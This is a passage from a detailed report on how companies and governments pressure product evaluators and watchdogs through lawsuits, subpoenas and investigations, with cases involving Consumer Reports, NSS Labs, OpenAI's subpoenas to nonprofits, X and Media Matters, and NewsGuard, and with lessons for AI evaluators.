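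The nonprofit would still need a lawyer willing to wait for payment. Even an early dismissal can also leave a defendant in court for years. Breyer dismissed X's suit against CCDH within eight months, but CCDH was still defending the appeal more than three years after X sued.

### Where anti-SLAPP laws fall short

Thirty-nine states had anti-SLAPP laws by March 2026, some much weaker than others, and Congress has not passed a national one. The state laws also do not cover federal claims, so Breyer had to dismiss X's computer fraud claim under ordinary rules. CrowdStrike's trade secret claim was federal too. Sleet called it "tenuous at best", but without it CrowdStrike could not have brought its case in federal court.

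Federal courts disagree about whether to apply these laws even to state claims. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applies much of California's law. The appeals courts that cover Texas and Georgia have refused to apply those states' laws, or earlier versions of them, because they conflict with federal procedure. The appeals court that covers New York refused to apply California's law for the same reason. A company that can choose where to sue can take advantage of these differences. X sued another watchdog, Media Matters, in federal court in Texas. It also has a case against Media Matters in Ireland, which the Ninth Circuit allowed to continue in December 2025, according to Varona's *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (2025).

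Anti-SLAPP protection in the Ninth Circuit weakened in October 2025, when the court ended defendants' right to appeal immediately after losing an anti-SLAPP motion. They may now have to go through a trial first, which is the expense the law is meant to spare them. A petition to restore immediate appeals was filed with the Supreme Court in March 2026.

The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024 and gave member states until May 7, 2026 to write it into national law. It covers academic research as well as journalism, and lets courts dismiss "manifestly unfounded" claims early and make the claimant pay. A claim can be weak without meeting that standard, though. The directive also covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. If a French company sued a French laboratory in Paris over a product sold only in France, the laboratory probably wouldn't be protected unless French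 law went further than the directive.

The American laws and the directive apply only once there is a lawsuit, so they do not prevent a company from sending a demand letter. Any kind of defendant can use them. After NSS dropped its antitrust suit, an industry standards body it had sued asked for legal fees under California's law (*NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020).

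### Careless wording and rigged tests

Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to end weak cases. Two older lawsuits against Consumers Union, then the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, show how courts handle a dispute over a product test when the company has some evidence that the evaluator was wrong.

Bose won its case over the loudspeaker review at trial. The engineer responsible for the test said that by instruments wandering "about the room" he had meant along the wall. The judge did not believe him and concluded that he had known the description was false. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1984, reasoning that the engineer may have chosen his words badly and then refused to admit it, but that this did not prove he had been lying when the review came out. The Court also required appeals judges to examine the evidence of knowing falsehood for themselves instead of deferring to the trial judge, which gives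 an evaluator who loses at trial a second chance.

Suzuki's case was more dangerous for evaluators because it concerned the test itself. In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle, "Not Acceptable" and said it "rolls over too easily". Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine mentioned the rating again in an anniversary issue. By then the magazine had also used the result in fundraising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki to Get Trial on SUV Claims*. Repeating an old finding in a new publication can give a company a new chance to sue, so evaluators have reason to check that they still stand by a score before using it in a donation appeal.

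Suzuki accused the magazine of rigging the test, citing among other evidence that testers had changed the course after the Samurai got through the original one without tipping. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2000, but the Ninth Circuit revived it two years later. Judge A. Wallace Tashima wrote for the majority that a jury could find that the magazine had "sought to produce a predetermined result", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The court decided only that Suzuki had enough evidence for a trial, not that the magazine had cheated.

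The magazine asked the full court to reconsider and lost, 13 to 11. Judge Alex Kozinski argued in dissent that the magazine had disclosed how it changed the test, and that a trial in such a case would end consumer ratings. Consumer Reports' *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* told the Supreme Court that the ruling let companies use a publisher's finances, or its disagreement with the government, as evidence against the publisher. Other groups warned that "virtually any product evaluation is at risk", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court denies review*. The Court declined to hear the case in 2003.

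Suzuki and the magazine settled the next year. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* reports that the magazine paid no damages and admitted no fault, and that both sides claimed a limited victory. Richard Samp, a lawyer whose organization had supported Suzuki in court, said that companies in such cases often want a public statement that restores their reputation more than money. The NSS settlement fits that description well.

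Few companies have evidence that a tester altered the test to get a failure, so the warning that all product evaluation was at risk was too broad. But AI evaluation can sometimes look like this. Red teamers keep changing their prompts until a model fails, because they want to know whether it can fail at all. This method is sound if the report explains it. But if a team tried 200 prompts, got four harmful answers and published only those four to show how the chatbot "typically" behaves, the company would have a good argument that the team knew the claim was false. A complete log of the attempts, with the reason for each change, would show whether the team had reported its results honestly.

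### When a published finding does harm

Companies also sue because a false finding can do serious damage. A current example is the comparison case, MeetingTV's lawsuit against Koi Security over a report on browser extensions. Koi published the report on December 30, 2025, and listed a MeetingTV web domain as part of a Chinese hacking operation. MeetingTV complained, and on February 12, 2026, Koi removed the domain, saying it had found "no evidence" of a connection to the hackers. MeetingTV sued on March 18 and later added as a defendant Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company that had bought Koi in April.

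The correction did not undo the report's effects. Security companies use research like Koi's to decide which websites to block. MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, told Axios that there were "hundreds of lists" and that many vendors had not answered his requests. By early June, some vendors had lowered the domain's rating from malicious to medium risk. MeetingTV says the report effectively destroyed its business, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist.

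MeetingTV has not proved that claim, and Koi's correction does not settle the case. Koi argues that its research is protected speech and that it never accused MeetingTV of being the hacker. It also says vendors may have blocked MeetingTV for other reasons, such as online complaints and a separate report by the security firm Proofpoint. Robertson says the Proofpoint dispute was resolved quickly. SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations* reports another unproved allegation by MeetingTV, that Koi published the research to show off its AI while negotiating its sale. Koi and Palo Alto Networks have asked the court to dismiss the case.

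Sleet advised CrowdStrike to answer a bad test with better evidence, but that would not have helped MeetingTV much. People who read a disputed review can also read the reply, but a reply does not affect software that blocks a website. Errors in AI ratings can spread similarly when one evaluator reuses another's scores, as the Future of Life Institute does with Stanford's. An evaluator who corrects a score should therefore also tell the organizations that reuse it.

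## Subpoenas to watchdog groups: the OpenAI case

A company can also put legal pressure on critics without suing them. A *subpoena* is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and either side in a lawsuit can serve one on people outside the case. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it.

This case is included for comparison. Most of the recipients were campaigners who had not tested or graded an OpenAI product, and OpenAI said it issued the subpoenas because of the Musk lawsuit. One recipient, the Future of Life Institute, does grade AI companies in its AI Safety Index. But OpenAI came second in the July 2026 edition, published long after the subpoenas, and no known evidence connects the subpoenas to any grade.

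### How a subpoena reaches outsiders

In an American federal case, a lawyer for either side can issue a subpoena without first asking a judge. Unlike a demand letter, a subpoena is risky to ignore because a court can punish people who disobey it. But the recipient can object in writing, normally within 14 days, and then does not have to produce the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order.

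A recipient can also go to court first and ask a judge to cancel ("quash") the subpoena or limit it with a protective order. Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder who once worked at OpenAI, asked for one or the other in *Non-Party Benjamin J. Mann's Notice of Motion and Motion to Quash* (Mann, 2025), when people suing OpenAI in a different case wanted to question him.

Judges allow only demands for information that are relevant and proportional to the case. They consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the parties' resources and whether the burden outweighs the benefit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy*. People and companies that aren't parties to the case get extra protection for confidential business documents. When plaintiffs suing OpenAI sought Microsoft's internal documents, Magistrate Judge Illman (2025)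 wrote that they had to show a substantial need for them.

Advocacy groups have a further defense under the First Amendment, because people may stop supporting a cause if their names become public. In 1958 the Supreme Court let the NAACP, a civil rights organization, withhold its membership list from the state of Alabama. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit let the campaign for California's ban on same-sex marriage withhold some internal messages from the people challenging the ban. A company can overcome this protection only by showing a strong need for the particular information.

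OpenAI also subpoenaed Meta, which can easily afford lawyers to contest a subpoena, as part of the Musk case. The dispute followed the usual steps. OpenAI served the subpoena in June 2025 to find out whether Meta had been involved in Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI. Meta objected in July, and OpenAI then asked the court to order Meta to comply, as Notebookcheck reports. Meta replied that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk and xAI, according to Malay Mail (2025).

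Small groups usually can't afford to comply with a subpoena or fight it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed would have to search their records extensively to comply, and that fighting the subpoenas in court would be just as expensive. Field (2025) quotes him in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, one of the fullest accounts of the case.

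If a subpoena might cover 6,000 of a group's messages, and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour can check 60 of them an hour, the review would cost $30,000. The Midas Project, one of the recipients, had taken in less than $75,000 in the previous year. A written objection costs much less, but a recipient needs to know it can object.

### The seven recipients

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 was trying to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the plan. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued to stop it. Many nonprofits also opposed it. The seven known subpoena recipients had all taken part in that debate or in campaigns on AI safety.

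| Recipient | What it had done | Its response |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Worked on a California AI safety bill, SB 53; filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments | Objected and handed over nothing |
| The Midas Project | Published a critical report on OpenAI; organized an open letter about the restructuring | Found a lawyer and avoided handing over everything requested |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigned on large-scale AI risks | Called the subpoenas "quite broad" |
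| San Francisco Foundation | Asked the attorney general to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets | Called its subpoena a "fishing expedition" |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Joined a campaign against the restructuring | No reply in Field's report |
| Ekō | Campaigned to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | No reply in Field's report |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Opposed the move to a for-profit company | Denied ties to Musk |

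Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, each received a subpoena in early August, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy brought the papers to Calvin's home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin told Field he was so surprised that he gave the deputy a fist bump. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that the company's law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often deliver legal papers part-time, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

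Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the organization. A man from a firm called Smoking Gun Investigations had first knocked on his door in Oklahoma on August 19, while Johnston was in California. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute received a personal subpoena in August, and the institute received its own on October 2.

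Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* has a misleading headline, because the man at Johnston's door was a process server. Musk's side used the same methods. Eslinger (2025) reports in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* that Musk's process servers and investigators tried 11 times to reach a former interim chief executive of OpenAI in person. So home delivery was not a special punishment for nonprofits, though it must have been more alarming for a lone campaigner than for an executive with security staff. The personal subpoenas went further than those sent to the organizations, because they could reach messages on private phones and accounts.

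### What OpenAI wanted to see

Kwon himself published the requests to Encode, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post very critical of the company, reproduces all nine. Five concerned Encode's possible links with Musk, including donations, any role he had in founding the group and any coordination with him. Two of these five also covered links with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth concerned bids to buy OpenAI.

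The other three requests had no such limit. OpenAI asked for the names of all Encode's funders, with the dates and amounts of their gifts. It also asked for all documents about OpenAI's governance and any possible change to it, and for all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". SB 53, which California's governor signed at the end of September, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Legislators were still debating the bill when Calvin received the subpoena.

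OpenAI made similar demands of the other groups. It asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources and for everything about OpenAI's governance. It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two more California bills: SB 1047, a safety bill the governor had vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have blocked the restructuring.

Johnston said that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and partner organization he had talked to about the restructuring. His description is fair, although the subpoena did not use those words. A literal reading would cover an email to a reporter about the restructuring, because such an email is a document about OpenAI's governance.

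Some of those conversations were confidential talks with former OpenAI employees, which Johnston drew on for his report, *The OpenAI Files*. Full compliance with the subpoena would have shown the company who had spoken to him. Evaluators who study a company's safety practices often need the same kind of source, and a former employee may refuse to talk to any evaluator if the company can later obtain the notes.

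### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI had a legal reason to ask about Musk. In April 2025 it filed counterclaims against him, and in August a judge allowed its claims about harassment and a "sham" takeover bid to go ahead, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). Proof that Musk had secretly paid groups to attack OpenAI could have supported the harassment claim.

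Fortune (2026) reports that, according to court filings, Musk approached Zuckerberg about financing the bid, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed up. On its website, OpenAI also accuses Musk of running a smear campaign through intermediaries. Even if that is true, it does not show that any of the seven groups took part.

Kwon gave his reasons in two posts on X in October. He wrote that Encode had been among the first outsiders to file in support of Musk and had not "fully disclosed" its funding. He found it odd that a safety organization would side with Musk. He said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in hurting OpenAI. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and said that a group with no relevant information could simply reply that it had none.

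In the second post, Kwon wrote that several other organizations, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He said this had raised questions about who was paying for them and whether they were coordinating. He also defended the request for "all" documents about SB 53 by saying that lawyers usually start with broad language and then negotiate over what the recipient will produce.

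Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes, potentially worth billions of dollars, in its competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The article also reports that OpenAI suspected a connection to Musk, who runs Tesla, partly because Jeffrey Gardner, the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had called Gardner a "prop" who was hiding one of its real opponents.

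### The case against the subpoenas

Encode and the Midas Project both said they had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk with "man I wish". The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. These are the groups' own statements, but neither Kwon's posts nor O'Leary's remarks included evidence that any of them was false.

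Johnston answered the "suddenly newly formed" charge by saying that his group was 19 months old. That puts its founding around March 2024, about five months before Musk filed his federal suit but only weeks after he filed an earlier one in state court. Kwon was therefore right that the dates are close, but they are poor evidence of a connection, because public interest in OpenAI was growing quickly and many people had their own reasons to start a watchdog group. Johnston had also published a comment that a secret ally would be unlikely to publish, saying that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

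Michael Page, a litigator who used to work at OpenAI, disputed Kwon's claim that the subpoenas were routine. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he accepted that OpenAI had a right to evidence about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were narrow and well founded. But Encode had only filed an *amicus brief*, in which an outsider advises the court on a legal question. Nonprofits often file such briefs, and Page said it was very unusual to subpoena them for it. Encode's brief also contained information about its funding. The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed briefs in the case, but Page wrote that they, like Encode, had campaigned against the restructuring. He had worked with several of the groups on one of those campaigns, so he was not neutral either.

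Kwon is partly right about negotiation, since lawyers do narrow broad requests, but that does not explain why OpenAI asked about SB 53. It requested all documents about the bill, "including" any about Musk's involvement, when it could have requested only those about his involvement. A three-person organization also needs a lawyer to negotiate. Encode found one who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

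Kwon also insisted that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to align it with other standards. During the negotiations, OpenAI had urged the governor's office to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) reports Calvin's argument that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements. Whether OpenAI's proposal amounts to opposing the bill depends partly on how opposition is defined, but the company clearly had an interest in learning how the bill's supporters were lobbying.

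Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but argued that OpenAI could fight him using what was already public. He wrote that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but accused it of "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

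Calvin believes that OpenAI used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The journalist Timothy Lee, who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way, but he suggested that OpenAI may instead have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon's posts fit Lee's explanation less well, because Kwon defended the requests after reading them and did not say that the lawyers had gone too far. No public document proves that OpenAI intended to intimidate its critics. The questions about Musk had a plausible purpose in the lawsuit, but the demands to identify every funder and hand over every message about SB 53 are much harder to justify.

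### What the court decided, and what followed

In August 2025, a judge who had earlier let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" the company was attempting. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gathers evidence. On August 29, a magistrate judge at least temporarily blocked further discovery into Musk's offer and any role Meta and Zuckerberg had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

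That ruling helped Meta directly. It matters to the nonprofits mainly because OpenAI had asked some of them about the same bid and the same two outsiders. It did not settle whether the nonprofits had to name their donors or hand over their messages about SB 53. More than a month after the ruling, the Future of Life Institute still received a subpoena.

Encode's dispute with OpenAI ended without a court fight. Calvin said the group had explained in writing why it would not hand over its private communications, and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon described the lawyers' exchanges as civil and said that Encode had denied having some of the documents and refused to discuss others. Discovery had closed by mid-October, and Kwon said most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered. OpenAI could have asked a judge to order Encode to answer but did not, which suggests that the information was not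 important enough to its defense to justify going to court, or that it expected to lose.

OpenAI completed its restructuring that month and continued to pursue Musk afterward. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that on April 6, 2026, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". This makes it more likely that OpenAI's suspicion of him was sincere, but that would not justify every request in its subpoenas.

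The trial between Musk and OpenAI opened on April 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026). A verdict for either side would not show whether the subpoenas were proper, because OpenAI could have been right about Musk and still have demanded too much from the nonprofits.

### The Midas Project's insurance

After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to insure the Midas Project against legal costs. He told Field that every insurer he approached had turned him down, and that at least one had cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. Landymore describes the cause slightly differently, as news coverage of the group's involvement in the lawsuit.

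The explanation is plausible. Suppose an insurer charges a small nonprofit $2,000 a year and expects a legal defense to cost $40,000. It loses money if more than one such client in twenty needs a defense each year. An insurer that reads about a subpoena from one of the world's most valuable private companies may well estimate a higher risk than that. Even a subpoena that a judge would quash creates legal bills, so the insurer does not need to believe that the nonprofit did anything wrong.

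Losing insurance is a separate harm from the subpoena, and successfully objecting to the subpoena does not undo it. A group without insurance is also in a weaker position when it next receives a demand letter from any company. OpenAI may not have foreseen this, and nobody has shown that it did.

Johnston is the only public source for the refusals, and he has not named the insurers. He applied only after the subpoenas, so no one can know what cover a one-person organization that publishes accusations against large companies could have bought before them. But one insurer mentioned the dispute, which is fairly direct evidence that it affected at least one decision.

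## How companies coordinate, and what has been proved

OpenAI suspected that its nonprofit critics were secretly working with Musk, but never published proof. Evaluators sometimes have similar suspicions about companies. They might suspect an arrangement if two low-rated companies attack the same study, or if a regulator investigates a rating service that a company has complained about. "Coordination" can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

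| Kind of coordination | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| One company combines lawyers, publicity and control of access | Several acts by that company over the same result | A single act, or a rule it already applied to everyone |
| Several companies act together | Messages, meetings or other signs of an agreement | Similar statements or similar contract terms |
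| A company enlists government | Proof that the company asked and that officials acted because of it | Officials who happen to dislike the same evaluator |

The first kind is the easiest to show because it requires no proof of an agreement. OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of malpractice, asked the journal to retract their paper and later set conditions for giving researchers access to its API. The company is responsible for all of these acts even if it never planned them as a campaign.

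### Why similar conduct proves little

American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that people who sue over such an agreement must give facts suggesting that the companies agreed, and that similar behavior alone isn't enough.

OpenEvidence and UpToDate both criticized the *Nature Medicine* study in which they did worse than general chatbots, but this is weak evidence that they coordinated, because each had an obvious reason to criticize it on its own. If each had a 90% chance of doing so independently, both would have done so 81% of the time without any agreement. A reader who began with a 5% suspicion that they had agreed to attack the study would therefore raise it to only about 6%, even if an agreement would have made both criticisms certain.

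The companies' statements also differed. OpenEvidence attacked the authors' honesty, while UpToDate addressed only their methods. It would be much more suspicious if both had sent the journal letters containing the same misquotation. If the chance of that were one in a thousand by accident and one in five under an agreement, a reader who had put the probability of an agreement at 5% should raise it to about 91%.

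### NSS Labs' boycott claim

A detailed comparison case of an alleged agreement against an evaluator comes from the security software industry rather than AI. On September 18, 2018, NSS Labs, the tester whose report CrowdStrike had tried to block in 2017, sued three security companies (CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET) and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2019) sets out what NSS alleged.

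AMTSO is a membership organization for companies that make or test security software. NSS belonged to it, but the software vendors could easily outvote the testers. According to NSS, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer organized a meeting of vendors at a San Francisco conference in February 2017, the month CrowdStrike sued NSS. The vendors allegedly agreed to have AMTSO write a testing standard and to refuse to deal with any tester who did not follow it.

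AMTSO adopted the standard in May 2018. According to NSS, Mark Kennedy of Symantec emailed the members on May 19 to say that Symantec would use the standard for all the private tests it commissioned and would not deal with testers who rejected it. Other vendors allegedly made the same announcement two days later at a meeting in Portland, Oregon. The agenda for a June meeting included an item called "Driving Adoption: Companies Requiring AMTSO Standards".

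NSS also accused the vendors of agreeing on license terms that banned comparative testing and stopped customers from letting testers use their copies. CrowdStrike's terms did contain such restrictions. But software companies have used no-benchmark clauses since the 1980s, so their presence in several contracts doesn't show that the vendors agreed with each other to include them.

The standard required testers to show vendors their test plan in advance, but did not prescribe how to test a product. NSS said advance notice would let vendors prepare their products for the test and cheat. That is a real danger, but advance notice can also prevent mistakes. If CrowdStrike had seen the settings first, it might have caught the configuration error that NSS later admitted. A tester can disclose the settings and still keep the attacks secret.

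CrowdStrike called the lawsuit "baseless" and accused NSS of getting products by "fraudulent means", according to CyberScoop's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*. The company said it supported independent testing and named three other organizations that had tested its products. ESET and AMTSO categorically denied the claims, and Symantec declined to comment. CrowdStrike left the case in 2019 as part of its settlement with NSS.

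### The Justice Department's narrow argument

Courts judge most business agreements by the *rule of reason*, which requires them to examine the companies' market power and the agreement's effect on competition. A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, are illegal *per se*, so nobody has to prove they harmed the market. NSS argued that a boycott of testers was illegal per se. AMTSO replied that a 2004 law exempts standards organizations from the per se rule.

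The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), filed on June 26, disputed AMTSO's claim to the exemption. The department argued that the law protects only organizations that balance competing interests, and that AMTSO had admitted having more vendors than testers. Even requiring 70% of the votes to approve a standard would not protect testers if vendors held 80% of the votes. The department asked the judge to wait to decide the question until AMTSO had produced evidence about its procedures. It took no position on whether anyone had conspired.

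Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed all the claims in August 2019 but let NSS file an amended complaint. ESET had a particularly good defense because NSS had not alleged that ESET attended the 2017 meeting or that its licenses banned testing, and ESET had voted against the standard. NSS's lawyer said at the hearing that ESET had wanted a stricter standard, but the complaint did not mention this. AMTSO had only adopted a voluntary standard by a vote of its members and did not hire testers itself.

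Symantec did not challenge the conspiracy allegations at that stage, so Freeman did not decide whether they were strong enough against Symantec, which had allegedly sent the email. She rejected the per se claims partly because she knew of no court that had applied the per se rule to this kind of standard-setting. *Ruling dismisses antitrust claims against AMTSO*, by AMTSO's lawyers at Schwabe, says that NSS had also failed to allege market power and that Freeman left the dispute over the 2004 exemption undecided. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* says that NSS needed to show damage to the market as a whole. Even if a boycott ruined one tester, a claim could fail that requirement if other testers could take its place.

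NSS filed a new complaint in October, and the defendants again asked Freeman to dismiss it. NSS withdrew the suit on December 3, the day before its response was due, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), Symantec's law firm. NSS Labs (2019) explained that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced" and that vendors were cooperating better with testers. An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit". In April 2020, Freeman refused to make NSS pay AMTSO's legal fees. AMTSO had asked her to apply California's anti-SLAPP law only if she declined to dismiss the case, and she never declined, as Docket Navigator's *Antitrust Report* (2020) explains.

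NSS's case ended before trial, so no court decided whether there had been a conspiracy. The Symantec email would show that one company had announced a policy. A message in which a vendor promised to boycott NSS if the others did too would have been much stronger evidence of a conspiracy.

### X's campaign against Media Matters

X sued Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors American media, in three countries. In November 2023 Media Matters reported that X had shown advertisements for major brands next to pro-Nazi posts, and several companies paused their advertising. The case is included only for comparison, because the report concerned a social network, not an AI product.

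Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". X sued in federal court in Texas, accusing Media Matters and the report's author, Eric Hananoki, of manipulating the platform's algorithms to damage its relationship with advertisers. If true, this is a serious objection, because a test that uses unusual steps to produce a bad result can show that the result is possible but gives little evidence of how often ordinary users would see it.

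X's subsidiaries also sued in Ireland and Singapore. Antitrust law treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiaries as one company, so there is no need to look for a secret agreement among them. Together, the lawsuits can still be a heavy burden, because a defendant may need different lawyers in each country to defend the same article.

In March 2025 Media Matters sued X for breach of contract over the three lawsuits, which it called "vendetta-driven", according to Michigan Public (2025). It relied on a clause in X's terms about where disputes should be heard. The next month a federal judge in California paused the Irish case but let the Singapore one continue, because the parties had probably already spent a lot on it, according to MLex's *X litigation against misinformation group in foreign countries partly paused* (2025). The judge refused to interfere with the Texas suit.

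The Ninth Circuit reversed the order in December 2025. It ruled that Media Matters had given up any right to use the clause by defending itself in Ireland for more than a year without mentioning it, according to MLex's *X Corp. gets US injunction barring foreign suits against Media Matters reversed* (2025). An evaluator sued in several countries should therefore check the contract for such a clause immediately. Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on the litigation, Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports.

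Media Matters also failed to move the Texas suit to California. An appeals court told the trial judge in July 2025 to reconsider the request, but the judge refused it again in September (Koenig, 2025, *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*). On April 23, 2026, a Texas judge ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*).

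### The government investigations of Media Matters

Government officials began their own investigations soon after X sued. The table gives the latest known position in each proceeding.

| Proceeding | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| X's Texas lawsuit | Continuing; the April 2026 order requires Media Matters to produce documents |
| X's suit in Ireland | Free to continue since December 2025; later developments unknown |
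| X's suit in Singapore | Not covered by the April 2025 order that paused the Irish suit; later developments unknown |
| Texas attorney general's demand | Blocked by a preliminary injunction, which an appeals court upheld in 2025 |
| Missouri attorney general's demand | Blocked by a preliminary injunction |
| Federal Trade Commission's demand | Withdrawn in April 2026; Media Matters ended its lawsuit in May |

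The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, demanded Media Matters' records in May 2025. It said it was investigating whether the group had colluded with advertisers that left X. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025), the FTC wanted financial statements, all of the group's studies of social media advertising, and the data and code needed to repeat them. It also asked for communications with people connected to several other organizations, some of which Musk had publicly criticized, according to Media Matters' complaint.

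In August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". In October, a divided appeals panel refused to suspend her order. The majority noted that the FTC had not said what law Media Matters might have broken, but left the agency free to show later that it would have made the demand anyway, as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) reports.

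The FTC withdrew the demand on April 16, 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising companies had "resolved the issues related to Media Matters". Media Matters (2026) attributes the withdrawal to the FTC's fear of losing the appeal. In the agreement that ended the dispute, the FTC promised never to issue a substantially similar demand to the group and confirmed that the group was not the target of an investigation.

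These rulings are good evidence that officials probably retaliated against Media Matters for its reporting, but much weaker evidence that X enlisted them. The investigations did follow Musk's threats, and in 2025 he became a senior adviser to President Trump. But the judges had to examine only the officials' motives, and didn't have to decide whether Musk or X had asked for the investigations. Some officials might have pursued a liberal watchdog without any request.

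X also brought a boycott claim against advertisers. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed it in March 2026 because X had not shown that an antitrust violation had harmed it, even if it had lost revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). The court in NSS's case had also required more than proof of lost business.

### NewsGuard, Newsmax and the FTC

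NewsGuard scores the reliability of news websites from 0 to 100, using nine published criteria such as whether a site corrects its errors. NewsGuard says that Newsmax, a conservative news company it rated lower than some conservative competitors, persuaded the FTC to damage NewsGuard's business. This is a comparison case because NewsGuard was rating news, not AI, and the direct pressure came from a government agency. Most of the details come from NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), so they are one side's allegations.

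Software places most online advertising, and an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, too many for an advertiser to check by hand. Some advertisers use NewsGuard's scores to decide where their ads should appear, so a low-rated site may lose money even if no one at the advertiser has read it.

Newsmax says NewsGuard is biased against conservative media. NewsGuard replies that Fox News scores higher than the liberal MSNBC, and that left-leaning sites have complained too. One of them, Consortium News, sued for defamation and lost in 2025. Newsmax began criticizing the ratings in 2022 and lobbied for a congressional investigation. House committees opened inquiries after Republicans took control in 2023.

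On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a 31-part demand for almost every document since its founding in 2018 and the names of all its customers. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages. It says its legal costs approached 30% of its revenue from helping advertisers choose sites, and that it had less than 0.1% of that market.

At the same time, the FTC was reviewing a merger between two advertising giants, Omnicom and Interpublic. The sequence of events is the best evidence of Newsmax's influence:

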